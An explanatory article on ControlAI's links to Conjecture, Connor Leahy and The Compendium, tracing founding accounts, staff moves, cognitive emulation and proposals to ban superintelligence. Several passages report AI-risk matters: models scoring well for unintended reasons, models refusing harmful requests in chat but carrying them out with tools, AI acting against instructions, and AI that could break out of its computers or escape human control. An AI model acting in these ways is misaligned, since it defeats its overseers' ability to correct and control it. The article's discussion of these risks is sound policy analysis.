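# ControlAI's ties to Conjecture, Connor Leahy and The Compendium

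## What Conjecture and ControlAI are

ControlAI is a non-profit organisation that campaigns for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. Conjecture is a for-profit London company, now closing, that did research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI in 2023, came from Conjecture. The two organisations are legally separate, but Connor Leahy, who co-founded Conjecture and was its chief executive until 2026, has been ControlAI's US director since that year.

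### AGI, superintelligence and the race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Some authors set the bar at the level of an ordinary office worker, others at expert performance in every field. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive abilities. Many people who fear superintelligence expect it to come soon after AGI, because AI research is itself intellectual work, so an AGI could help design its successor.

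Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Developers build a modern AI model by running a training program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. A model can score well for reasons its developers did not intend. In a chatbot this may lead to a strange or rude answer, but it could do far more damage in a system more capable than the people supervising it. The extreme case is extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans.

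The race to AGI is the competition among companies and states to build it first, with each citing the others as a reason not to slow down. Two laboratories might both think another year of safety work would be wise, but if only one waits, the other gets there first, perhaps with less care. So both continue, and although each may be reasoning sensibly about its own position, neither gets the outcome it wanted. People who see the problem this way tend to look for a rule that binds every developer at once, since one developer's restraint changes little.

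### Conjecture's founders and backers

Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in 2022. A team of four had started work in late 2021, and the company registered in the UK on 9 March 2022. A month later, it announced its launch on AI safety community forums in *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, giving its aim as scaling up alignment research. By 2023 it had more than twenty employees.

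Most of Conjecture's founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, a loose volunteer collective that built large language models and released them for free. In 2019, while still a student, Leahy built a setup in his dormitory room to train a model similar to GPT-2, while OpenAI was withholding the full version of its own. He, Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020, at first to reproduce GPT-3. The volunteers released a large text dataset named The Pile that December, then a series of models. GPT-J-6B, released in June 2021, was the largest open GPT-3-style model at the time. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022, weeks before Conjecture launched.

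Conjecture's founders had built large models themselves before they began to warn about them. Their work on open models is an unexpected background for people who would go on to oppose the race to AGI, since anyone can use an open model, including people who want to build a stronger one. But there was also a safety case for openness, because researchers outside the big companies could hardly study the inner workings of models they had no access to.

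Conjecture took venture capital. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, classes it as a for-profit research organisation and lists its backers:

- Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the software platform GitHub
- Daniel Gross, an entrepreneur and investor
- Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe
- Arthur Breitman, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Tezos
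- Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI
- Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, seven months after Conjecture's launch

Investors of this kind normally expect a return, and alignment research has no obvious product to sell, so a company that takes their money must eventually find a product or backers who do not mind. The backers do not seem to have held formal control. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a business-data firm's profile compiled from the UK register around January 2026, lists Leahy as the only director and the only "person with significant control". In British company law, that term usually means someone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes. Black had resigned as a director on 20 December 2023.

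### The first research agenda

Conjecture began with a fairly broad programme. *Conjecture (org)* (2022), an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much alignment research first appears, lists its initial directions as new frames for reasoning about large language models, scalable mechanistic interpretability, and the history and philosophy of alignment.

The work on "frames" started from the problem that people tend to picture a language model as a single character with beliefs and aims. Researchers at Conjecture helped develop a rival view, in which the model is a simulator that continues whatever text it receives and can produce a physicist or a con man depending on the prompt. If that is right, asking what the model itself wants may be the wrong question, and a safety test that examines only one character could miss the others.

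Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what computation goes on inside a trained network. The hard part is making it scalable, because a method that needs weeks of expert attention for one small circuit will never cover a model with billions of parameters. In one of the company's better-received posts, Black and his colleague Beren Millidge used the singular value decomposition, a standard piece of linear algebra, to break a model's weight matrices into their main directions. When they translated those directions into words from the model's vocabulary, many had recognisable themes. A computer can do most of this automatically, which made the method relevant to scaling.

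Adam Shimi did most of the historical and philosophical work, writing about the unexamined assumptions that researchers bring to alignment. In 2022 he also ran Refine, an incubator at Conjecture meant to turn newcomers into independent researchers with their own agendas. He later said it fell short of that goal.

### Cognitive Emulation

In early 2023 Conjecture turned to a single idea, cognitive emulation (CoEm), which Leahy and Alfour set out in a post titled "Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal". They proposed building AI whose reasoning stays bounded and understandable, instead of ever larger opaque models.

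Part of the motive was Leahy's low opinion of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method AI companies were using to make chatbots behave. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that rate well. Leahy told TIME in February 2023 that this was like putting a smiling mask on something alien, one that stays on in ordinary use but slips when the model gets an unusual prompt. If he was right, improving the outputs further would not help much, because the problem was how the system produced them.

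Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a footbridge can carry a larger crowd. A large language model takes in the drawings and gives an answer, perhaps with an explanation, but nobody can be sure that the explanation matches the computation that produced the answer. A system built for cognitive emulation would follow the same steps as a human engineer. It would list the loads, look up the strength of the steel, calculate the stress on each beam and compare the results with the safety margin. Ordinary software could do some of these steps and small models the others, and a person could inspect every one. The builders would also know roughly in advance what the system could not do, as an employer does with a competent engineer.

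The purpose of CoEm was this last property, a known limit on capability. Its advocates wanted useful systems that stayed below the level at which control becomes doubtful, rather than a safe superintelligence. In that respect, CoEm resembles a ban on superintelligence carried out through engineering.

Readers objected at the time that CoEm would matter only if Conjecture succeeded on a very large scale, because it required developers to build AI differently from the ground up. They argued that a small company in a large field usually has influence by making parts that others can add to their own work, as Conjecture had done with its interpretability research. CoEm's defenders answered that nobody had a convincing solution to alignment, so a proposal unlike all the others was more valuable, even if it would probably fail.

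Breaking a task into steps that people can check takes time and money, and it gives up anything a large model can do that nobody knows how to break down this way. A company that works like this will probably lose ground to competitors that don't. Bounded AI therefore protects people only if something stops other developers from building the unbounded kind, which a law could do but a research company can't do by itself. Anyone who believed in CoEm therefore had a reason to want an organisation like ControlAI, though it would be an overstatement to say that CoEm led to it.

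### How Conjecture ended

The company was already shrinking in 2024. According to Endole, its staff fell from 25 to 21 that year, and its cash in the bank fell from about £7.7 million to £2.86 million. At that rate, and with no new money, the cash would have run out in the second half of 2025. This is a rough estimate, because the company did not report its turnover and also held other assets.

Conjecture was solvent at the end of 2024 and could pay its debts more than ten times over. During the year, its liabilities fell from roughly £21 million to £376,000, and its net assets rose from about -£12 million to almost £4 million. Its cash fell by less than a quarter as much as its liabilities, so repayment out of existing cash does not explain the change. Because Conjecture is venture-backed, the most likely explanation is that investors' advances became shares or that the lenders cancelled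 them, though the summary figures are not detailed enough to confirm this.

In March 2026 Leahy announced in his Substack newsletter that the Conjecture project was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised, as its US director. The post, "Conjecture: A Retrospective", has almost the same title as the 2022 review that Conjecture's founders wrote of their first eight months.

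Conjecture is best described as winding down since March 2026, as its formal dissolution is unconfirmed. Under British law, a company can stop work and let its staff go but still exist for years, until the registrar strikes it off or a liquidation is complete. Endole's profile, compiled about two months before Leahy's announcement, listed Conjecture Ltd as active and up to date with its filings. Its accounts for 2025 were not due until 30 September 2026.

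### ControlAI

ControlAI's central demand is a ban on developing superintelligent AI, by anyone and in any country. *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of its campaign, argues that such a system could arrive before 2030 and that no method exists to contain or control it. The page defines superintelligent AI as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", whereas the usual definition concerns cognitive ability. A system could outperform every human at mathematics, law and medicine and still be less powerful than a state with an army. ControlAI's wording makes the danger easy to grasp and leaves today's commercial products outside the ban. It is less helpful for drafting a law, because a regulator would need to recognise such a system before it existed, based on something measurable like the computing power used in training or test results during development.

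ControlAI's legal forms suit campaigning. According to its *About Us* page, it operates in the UK as a private company limited by guarantee and in the US as a 501(c)(4). A company limited by guarantee has no shareholders, only members who promise a small sum towards its debts if it fails, so Conjecture's backers could not have bought shares in ControlAI. The American form is a tax category for non-profits that may lobby without the limits placed on charities, but their donors generally cannot deduct gifts from taxable income. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and that over 125 lawmakers in the UK and 30 in Canada support its campaign. The British supporters sit in both houses of Parliament and include a former minister for AI, Viscount Camrose. They are a small minority, since the House of Commons alone has 650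 seats, and supporting the campaign does not commit them to vote for a bill.

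## Who founded ControlAI and who moved there from Conjecture

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023 with help from Gabriel Alfour. Connor Leahy campaigned with the group from its first weeks and advised it before joining its staff in 2026. Some accounts also call Leahy a co-founder, but the evidence for that is weak.

Part of the confusion comes from using "founder", "adviser" and "employee" loosely. A founder sets up an organisation and takes responsibility for it, unlike people who may help with ideas, money or introductions and then go back to their own jobs. An adviser may give advice every day or twice a year, and the title alone doesn't imply pay or a vote. An employee works for the organisation and answers to its management. Leahy's relation to ControlAI has changed over time, so any claim about it should include a date.

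### Conflicting accounts of the founding

By its own account, ControlAI has one founder, Andrea Miotti. Its profile *Andrea Miotti* gives his title as founder and CEO. A June 2026 copy of another ControlAI profile, *Gabriel Alfour*, says that Alfour "helped Andrea Miotti found ControlAI" but does not explain how he helped.

The main rival account is in Longterm Wiki's *Personnel*, part of an online database about AI safety, which lists Leahy as "Co-Founder & Advisor" from November 2023. The database rates this as confirmed with 95% confidence, based on a check dated 4 April 2026 in which a small language model compared the entry with a single sentence stating that Leahy had cofounded the group that November. The check showed that the sentence matched the entry, but could not show whether the sentence was true. The sentence came from an online biography that has since removed the claim and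 now describes Leahy as working with ControlAI to press for a pause in AGI development.

People have also traced the co-founder claim to TIME's January 2024 interview, *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*. The interview never mentions ControlAI and introduces Leahy only as chief executive of Conjecture.

The November date is wrong. ControlAI says it began in October 2023, and it published an opinion poll that month. The error is a reason to trust the sentence less, though it doesn't prove that the role is wrong too.

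ControlAI's version is its own account, and a campaign group might prefer not to count the head of an AI company among its founders. But ControlAI openly credits Alfour, who co-founded Conjecture, so it does not seem to be hiding the connection. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, written while Leahy still ran Conjecture, calls ControlAI "an offshoot of Conjecture". That description fits either version, whether ControlAI had one founder or three.

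The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "cofounder". Leahy ran Conjecture, where Miotti had worked, and publicly promoted ControlAI from its first month. He very probably knew of the plan and may well have shaped it, and some people will call him a cofounder on that basis. If the word covers only people who set up the organisation and were responsible for it, the record supports Miotti alone, with Alfour as a helper.

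### Miotti's work at Conjecture

Miotti worked on strategy and policy at Conjecture. In late 2022 he was involved in a series of discussions that the company hosted between alignment researchers to identify where they disagreed. In February 2023 he and Alfour published "AGI in sight: our look at the game board" on LessWrong. They thought there was a significant chance of AGI within five years. Researchers had once named many obstacles to AGI, most of which had since been overcome, and Miotti and Alfour could think of none left that would withstand more than about six months of serious effort. This is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out obstacles that nobody has thought of yet.

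His best-known proposal from this period is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which he published with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis in October 2023. A group of states would sign an agreement banning all advanced AI development on their territory except in one shared, highly secure institution focused on safety. The member states would fund the institution together and share its benefits. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as a model that only reads X-rays.

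MAGIC directly addresses the race to AGI. A laboratory has much less reason to hurry if it knows that no rival may train a more powerful model, and the consortium could take as long as it needed. The difficulties are political. Whoever controlled the consortium would control an extraordinarily powerful technology, and a state that refused to sign could start its own project. The three authors chose not to address whether governments would agree to a moratorium or what laws would enforce it. They presented MAGIC as a possible end point for policy.

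Miotti discussed enforcement in more detail in "Taking control", a paper he wrote with Akash Wasil that same month. Besides MAGIC, it proposes a global compute cap, a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so an inspector can estimate the computing power used from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing power, so a cap that is safe one year may be too loose a few years later.

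ControlAI's current demand is stricter than MAGIC, the consortium proposed in the 2023 paper. MAGIC would have moved advanced AI research into one place and let it continue there, but ControlAI's ban has no such exception. A MAGIC that was itself forbidden to build superintelligence would satisfy both proposals, though the 2023 paper was mainly about who should do the work, and ControlAI now campaigns against anyone doing it.

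It is unclear exactly when Miotti left Conjecture. Both papers came out the month ControlAI began, so he probably wrote at least some of them while still at Conjecture.

### The campaign around the Bletchley summit

ControlAI started a few weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit, which was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It initially aimed to stop the summit from endorsing responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities as they become more powerful, and to have certain protections in place before they pass each threshold. Anthropic had published the first such policy in September.

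ControlAI argues in its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* that these policies only looked cautious and would let the companies scale up their models "without limits or guardrails". This is too strong, because Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if its protections fell behind its models. ControlAI's complaint is stronger if it was about who decides, because Anthropic chose the thresholds, ran the tests and could rewrite the policy later.

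ControlAI also says the major laboratories admitted a 10–25% chance that AGI would wipe out humanity. The range appears to come from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave it that autumn as his personal estimate of the chance that something would go catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Amodei was not speaking for the other companies, and a catastrophe on that scale would not necessarily kill everyone.

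ControlAI was still a new group when it hired a blimp to fly over the summit. Transformer recalls the blimp as the most memorable of the group's advertisements. ControlAI also commissioned a YouGov poll, in which 74% of British respondents thought it important to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities and 60% supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Poll results on unfamiliar subjects depend a good deal on how the questions are worded, but ControlAI could show these to politicians.

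The Guardian reported on 20 October 2023 that Leahy had been invited to the summit and expected it to achieve very little. He warned that if people built systems better than themselves at business, politics and science, and failed to control them, the future would belong to those systems. He was also working with ControlAI to get governments to pause AGI development. The report places him in the campaign within weeks of ControlAI's start, but he could have been working with the group as an adviser, an ally or a founder.

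ControlAI says it made AI a front-page subject in Britain, turned the government away from scaling policies and kept them out of the summit's communiqué. The communiqué does leave them out. But 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union had to agree on the text, and such documents tend to avoid specific policies whether or not anyone campaigns against them. A few days before the summit, the British government also published a list of recommended safety practices for AI companies, with "responsible capability scaling" as the first item. So the idea remained in British policy, even if, as ControlAI reports, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak avoided the phrase when asked about it.

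Another claimed achievement is a speech in which Sunak recognised AI as a major extinction risk. Sunak quoted a well-known statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but he also described losing control of AI as an unlikely, extreme case and told people not to lose sleep over it. That was still more than most heads of government had said at the time. The summit's organisers had been working on the subject for months before ControlAI existed.

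The heading "Nov - Dec 2023" on the campaign's own page is probably a mistake. Most of the work must have come before the summit, and a copy of ControlAI's campaign index in Longterm Wiki dates the campaign to October 2023 and the next one, on the European Union's AI Act, to November and December.

### Leahy and the deepfakes campaign

From December 2023 to June 2024, ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes, which are AI-generated images or recordings that imitate real people. ControlAI says in *Campaign against Deepfakes* that it built an international coalition, mostly of organisations with no previous interest in AI risk, and drafted bills for the US and the UK.

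Leahy was making the same case at the time without mentioning the group. He went to Davos in January 2024, during the World Economic Forum, to speak on a panel about deepfakes, and told TIME that punishing the people who use the technology is not enough. He wanted everyone in the supply chain to be liable, including those who develop, distribute or host a deepfake system. He compared this with the law on child sexual abuse material, which also covers producers and distributors. He thought the authorities would not need to catch every offender, because a real risk of punishment would change a developer's decision to release a tool.

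The choice of deepfakes was tactical. Nearly everyone dislikes them, and Leahy hoped that politicians who had learned to regulate the makers of one harmful technology could then do the same for AGI. Liability for distributors, if extended to language models, might have applied to his own EleutherAI. Leahy described the deepfake proposal as only a first step. For AGI itself, he proposed an international compute cap, which Miotti and Wasil had also proposed three months earlier.

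The overlap in subject, timing and policy shows close cooperation in early 2024, but not what title Leahy held. The date he became an adviser is unknown.

### Who moved from Conjecture

ControlAI's lists of its people have changed over time. A copy of its team page archived in May 2026 has nine names and no advisers. The page was probably out of date by then, because it omits Leahy, who had announced two months earlier that he was joining.

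Two of the nine, Miotti and Adam Shimi, definitely came from Conjecture. Shimi ran the company's Refine incubator before becoming a policy researcher at ControlAI. Max Winga, a policy analyst, seems to have been a safety researcher at Conjecture before joining, but the evidence for this is thinner. The other six have no known Conjecture past. Adding Leahy to the list would make the overlap three in ten, or four in ten with Winga.

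| Person | At Conjecture | At ControlAI | Dates | Source for ControlAI role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Miotti | Strategy and policy | Founder and CEO | Left Conjecture around 2023; ControlAI since October 2023 | ControlAI |
| Connor Leahy | Co-founder and CEO | Adviser, then US director | Conjecture 2022–2026; US director since 2026 | Leahy's newsletter; Modern CTO |
| Gabriel Alfour | Co-founder | Helped to found it | Conjecture from 2022; helped in 2023 | ControlAI |
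| Adam Shimi | Researcher, ran Refine | Policy researcher | At Conjecture in 2022; date of move unknown | ControlAI |
| Max Winga | Safety researcher (probable) | Policy analyst | Date of move unknown | ControlAI |
| Mathias Bonde | None known | Head of advocacy | On the May 2026 copy | ControlAI |
| Sophie Toura | None known | Operations lead | On the May 2026 copy | ControlAI |
| Leticia García Martínez | None known | Senior policy adviser, UK | On the May 2026 copy | ControlAI |
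| Max Hernandez-Zapata | None known | Policy adviser, US | On the May 2026 copy | ControlAI |
| Tolga Bilge | None known | Policy researcher | On the May 2026 copy | ControlAI |
| Max Salmon | None known | Campaigns strategist | On the May 2026 copy | ControlAI |

### Leahy as US director

Leahy, previously an adviser to ControlAI, took a job there in March 2026. *Connor Leahy*, a guest page from the American news programme Democracy Now!, lists him as "U.S. executive director", while *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, an episode of the Modern CTO podcast, lists him as "US Director". These are almost certainly the same post.

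ControlAI already had some American operation when Leahy took the post. The lobby register of the Bundestag, the German parliament, lists ControlAI at an address in Washington, with a financial year from February to December 2025. The February start suggests that the American organisation was set up around then, about a year before Leahy's appointment. Its main source of money was donations. A team list from before Leahy was added also includes a policy adviser for the US, Hernandez-Zapata.

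The visible part of Leahy's job is public argument. On the podcast, he argued that banning superintelligence is safer than pretending to understand it already, and in September 2026 he asked in the American press whether some of what AI models had done against instructions might be criminal. The US organisation's legal form also lets Leahy put much of its effort into lobbying. It is not known how he divides his time between public argument and lobbying.

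Miotti still runs the organisation as a whole. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described him as its founder and CEO in April, a month after Leahy's announcement. Leahy therefore now works for a group led by a former member of his staff.

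## The Compendium and the case against racing to AGI

*The Compendium* is a long online document about the risk of extinction from AGI. Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi published it in late 2024 for readers with no knowledge of AI. Specialists already knew most of the arguments, but Leahy and colleagues thought nobody had yet combined them into one worldview.

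When The Compendium appeared, Leahy still ran Conjecture, which Alfour had co-founded, and Miotti ran ControlAI. Scammell appears to have been Conjecture's chief operating officer. It is unclear which of the two organisations employed Shimi that autumn. Neither the announcement nor the document's front page names a publisher or funder, so there is no evidence that either organisation paid for it. But the heads of both co-wrote it, so the lack of a named publisher or funder is only weak evidence that it was independent of them.

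The Compendium describes itself as a living document, and readers soon found things to correct. The first version said that electricity was the factor most likely to slow AI progress and that a data centre could use as much as 1,000 American households. One reader calculated that a cluster of 100,000 high-end chips draws as much power as about 121,000 households. The original figure is much closer to correct if it meant the energy for a single training run. The authors promised to check it and said a second version would suggest more ambitious projects for experienced readers.

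### The argument

In the authors' order, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies make AI more capable mainly by adding chips, data and money, without understanding how the resulting systems work.
2. AGI could take over AI research, so it would quickly lead to superintelligence and then to something far stronger.
3. Systems that powerful could wipe out humanity through indifference, without any malice.
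4. Keeping control of them would take scientific breakthroughs and enormous sums, and there is probably too little time. Present safety research and governance are not on track.
5. The people driving the race believe that whoever builds AGI first will gain extreme power.
6. The public must oppose the race and build global institutions mature enough to manage the technology.

### From today's models to superintelligence

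Few researchers would dispute that developers understand their models poorly. Leahy makes this point by describing modern AI as "grown" in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024).

The claim that this method leads to AGI is more controversial. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* presents AGI as largely a commercial story, and ChatGPT as brilliant marketing for the idea that bigger advances were coming soon. It cites OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which reportedly defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Leahy and colleagues answer doubts about AGI by arguing that nobody has a formal theory of intelligence, so people must judge by what they observe, and that AI keeps passing human benchmarks.

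Later developments have supported that answer. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" (*Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Altman has an interest in people believing this, but marketing can't explain the abilities models have gained since 2024.

There is less evidence about the step from AGI to superintelligence. The Compendium says an AI about as smart as humanity could pass every scientific frontier within weeks or months. Some readers expected a more gradual change, and the need to run physical experiments and build chip factories would presumably slow progress. A gradual rise would give people more time to notice trouble, but they could still lose control in the end.

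### Indifference and extinction

The Compendium's argument that AI could cause human extinction relies heavily on a comparison with how humans have treated other animals. Humans have driven many species extinct without hating them, often by clearing the land they lived on, and an AI far more powerful than humans might treat us the same way.

Readers pointed out that the comparison with animals can also support the opposite conclusion, because people build nature reserves and are even trying to bring back the mammoth. Others asked why an AI with slightly wrong values would become deadly as it grew stronger, when current chatbots seem to understand human values fairly well. The authors accepted that this part needed more detail, and said the complaint came mostly from technical readers. It is the weakest part of the document, because the comparison gives no reason to expect that developers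 would end up with an indifferent superintelligence, though one would clearly be dangerous.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is more hopeful. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues that alignment is about robust, reasonable compliance rather than love of humanity, and that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. If he is right about compliance, developers can build a powerful system without first settling what everyone on Earth values, which the Compendium treats as one of the hardest parts of the problem. Survival seems plausible if there are many powerful systems and most of them obey people, since those could help contain one that doesn't. The Compendium warns of a system so far ahead that nothing could contain it. Barak also argues that AI safety will not be solved on its own or by an "AI scientist".

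### Safety research and the careful developer

The Compendium calls much of today's safety work whack-a-mole, because developers train away each bad behaviour they notice without addressing its cause. One reader brought up experiments in which models that refused harmful requests in conversation carried them out once they had tools such as a web browser. Another replied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, still refused in 85% of cases. So the training carried over at least partly to new settings, and better models may do better still. Whether that refusal rate is good enough depends on how much harm a model could do in the cases where it doesn't refuse.

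Several companies hope that AI will eventually do most of the safety research itself. The Compendium objects that people would still have to check the results, like preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. A more optimistic reader pictured smart scientists reviewing the work of somewhat smarter ones, who would have to reveal all their thinking in progress. This is mostly the same disagreement about speed, because the preschooler comparison applies only if AI gets far ahead of its reviewers before they have learned to supervise it.

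Anthropic justifies building powerful AI by arguing that somebody will build it anyway, so developers who take safety seriously should be among the leaders, where they can study the strongest models and influence the rules. Leahy and colleagues reply that the companies in the race have co-opted many safety and governance efforts. They also accuse Anthropic of breaking its word by releasing a leading model after saying it did not wish to speed up progress. Their quotation omits Anthropic's explanation, in the same passage, that it held back the first Claude in 2022 and released it only after the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had shrunk.

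The careful-developer argument can be right for a company that really is more careful than the others. But every leading laboratory can believe it is the careful one, so The Compendium calls for a rule that applies to all of them.

### China and verification

The usual objection to a ban is that it would give China the lead. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The Compendium says that companies are stoking this kind of rivalry to justify their own racing. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, since China could still pursue AGI whatever the companies' motives are.

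*We're all in this together*, a discussion on LessWrong, offers a better answer: China's leaders don't want to die any more than America's do, and they would presumably believe in an approaching asteroid if they saw the evidence. A counterargument in the discussion is that many people think future AI can be controlled, and to them, whoever loses the race loses everything. The asteroid comparison is too generous, because nobody can calculate the danger from AI the way astronomers can calculate an orbit. Both governments would have to act on a risk that experts still argue about.

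They would also need to check on each other. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, propose a coalition led by the US and China. It would impose a compute cap like the one Miotti and Wasil proposed, track AI chips and forbid some research, but let people keep using current, safe AI. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding a large data centre, but a small team with a clever new training method is much harder to find. The proposal shows that verification is possible in part, but that it would considerably restrict scientific freedom.

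*Radical Optionality* instead recommends that governments build strong regulators with flexible powers and good information, while putting almost no burden on companies for now. This approach suits anyone who is unsure how dangerous AI will become. But if AI advances as fast as *The Compendium* predicts, even a well-informed regulator could learn of a danger too late.

### Who drives the race

The Compendium blames the race to AGI on "ideologically motivated" people who see building it as the main quest of the age, backed by Big Tech and soon by governments. AI Now puts more weight on money. Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres also blame an ideology, but they define it broadly enough to include much of the Compendium's own audience. Torres argues in *TESCREAL* that the race grew out of a group of movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. The Compendium's authors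 announced it on LessWrong and the EA Forum, the main forums for rationalists and effective altruists.

All three accounts are probably partly right, and the policy doesn't depend much on choosing between them. A binding limit would stop a company whether it wanted profit or wanted to transform humanity. Motives matter more for predicting who would try to evade the limit.

The Compendium recommends that ordinary readers take civic action, communicate publicly and coordinate with others. One sympathetic reader found it odd to call this the most important issue in the world and then tell people to post on Twitter and talk to their friends. Its writers had drafted a section on how such small actions could add up to preventing extinction, but cut it shortly before publication because they couldn't get the point across in time. ControlAI's lobbying fills part of the gap between these small actions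 and the scale of the problem, since lawmakers can do things that worried readers can't.

### The same view before 2024

Conjecture's staff were already very pessimistic about AI in April 2023, when Maris Sala surveyed them. The company published the results that May (Conjecture, 2023). Of 23 respondents, 22 answered each question about risk. Their median estimate was a 70% chance that people's inability to control AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the average was 59%. When the question also covered deliberate misuse, the median rose to 80% and the average to 71%. Nobody put either risk below 10%.

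Eighteen people also estimated when AGI would arrive, and most chose 2030 or 2035. The forecasting site Metaculus, whose users expected it in 2031, had probably influenced them. The questions on risk set no time limit, which pushes estimates up, and people who expect disaster are more likely to join a company that is trying to prevent one. In February 2026, leaders and researchers in the wider field answered a similar question about the period before 2100, and their median answer was 25%. Such odds can't be determined scientifically, so the survey is best read as a record of what Conjecture's people believed.

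That October Leahy and Alfour attacked allies who believed AGI progress should stop but campaigned for something milder. Their essay, "Lying Is Cowardice, Not Strategy", argues that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. They were especially angry about responsible scaling policies, which they said Dario Amodei had used to make a moratorium look extreme. They also complained that the safety researcher Paul Christiano had kept silent about a halt. They argued that each person who stayed quiet made it harder for others to speak.

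A reader objected that someone can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 without lying, provided they don't hide the higher figure. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine the essay's better point, because Leahy and Alfour were mainly complaining about people who hid what they wanted. One participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* agreed that unstated beliefs make honesty harder for others, but thought the talk of lying and cowardice was "off". Since moving to Washington, the participant had become more sympathetic to people who work with governments. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up by one of the two men, expresses disappointment with critics who argued that lies of omission are not lies.

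The essay puts the risk of everyone dying at "more than a 10% chance", far below the median in Conjecture's own survey. A low figure is easier for others to endorse. Using it was a tactical choice of the sort the essay warns against, though it hardly concealed the higher estimate, since the survey had been public for five months.

By the essay's standard, ControlAI can support modest laws because it openly wants more. In July 2026, it backed a bipartisan AI "kill switch" bill. The bill would make companies report certain incidents and preserve records for investigators, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* from the Office of Rep. Lieu.

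### Halting AGI or banning superintelligence

The texts agree about the danger but would stop different things.

| Text | Date | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Leahy and Alfour's essay | October 2023 | All progress towards AGI |
| *A Narrow Path* | October 2024 | Superintelligence, for 20 years |
| Leahy and colleagues' Compendium | Late 2024 | The race to AGI, until global governance is mature enough |
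| ControlAI's front page | 2026 | Superintelligence |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds people across many tasks, with a temporary pause on advanced AI |

*A Narrow Path* is ControlAI's most detailed plan. Miotti and three co-authors proposed to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, use that time to build stable international institutions, and only then develop what a podcast summary calls "safe, transformative AI". To keep well clear of superintelligence, they would also ban some of the steps towards it, such as AI that improves other AI at machine speed or can break out of the computers it runs on. In a later, harsher post, Leahy criticized people who want to build a "safe" superintelligence, including one that would love humanity.

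ControlAI's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* aims for a ban on superintelligence alone, which is easier to defend in public than a halt to AGI. But if AGI leads to superintelligence within months, as *The Compendium* predicts, a ban that takes effect only at superintelligence would come too late. Regulators would have to stop development earlier, perhaps before AGI. The two demands are therefore closer in practice than they sound, and *A Narrow Path* accounts for this in its restrictions.

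Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, and Leahy welcomed it on LessWrong as the first American bill to propose banning superintelligent AI. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Many people would call AI that meets the first criterion AGI. ControlAI's front page uses a much narrower definition, covering only systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined.

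The difference mattered on the day of the announcement. OpenAI released its Astra model within a few hours of it, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as AGI, as reported in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the bill would outlaw a product already in use, and the federal agency it creates would have to supervise the product's destruction. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison, so lawmakers would need a much clearer definition. The bill may still help the campaign without passing. The LessWrong post *A superintelligence bill was just introduced* argues that Sanders's large following could change which policies politicians are willing to discuss. In 2023, Leahy and Alfour had hoped that plain speaking would have the same effect.

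### Conjecture's own products

Conjecture was trying to sell AI while its leaders campaigned against the race to AGI. It had released a speech transcription tool, and on 2 December 2024, soon after the Compendium appeared, it published a roadmap for what it called "cognitive software". It presented this as a "build path towards a good future". Conjecture argued that people could have useful AI without opaque models that keep getting more powerful, and that a company could prove this by building such AI. Sales would also have helped pay for research.

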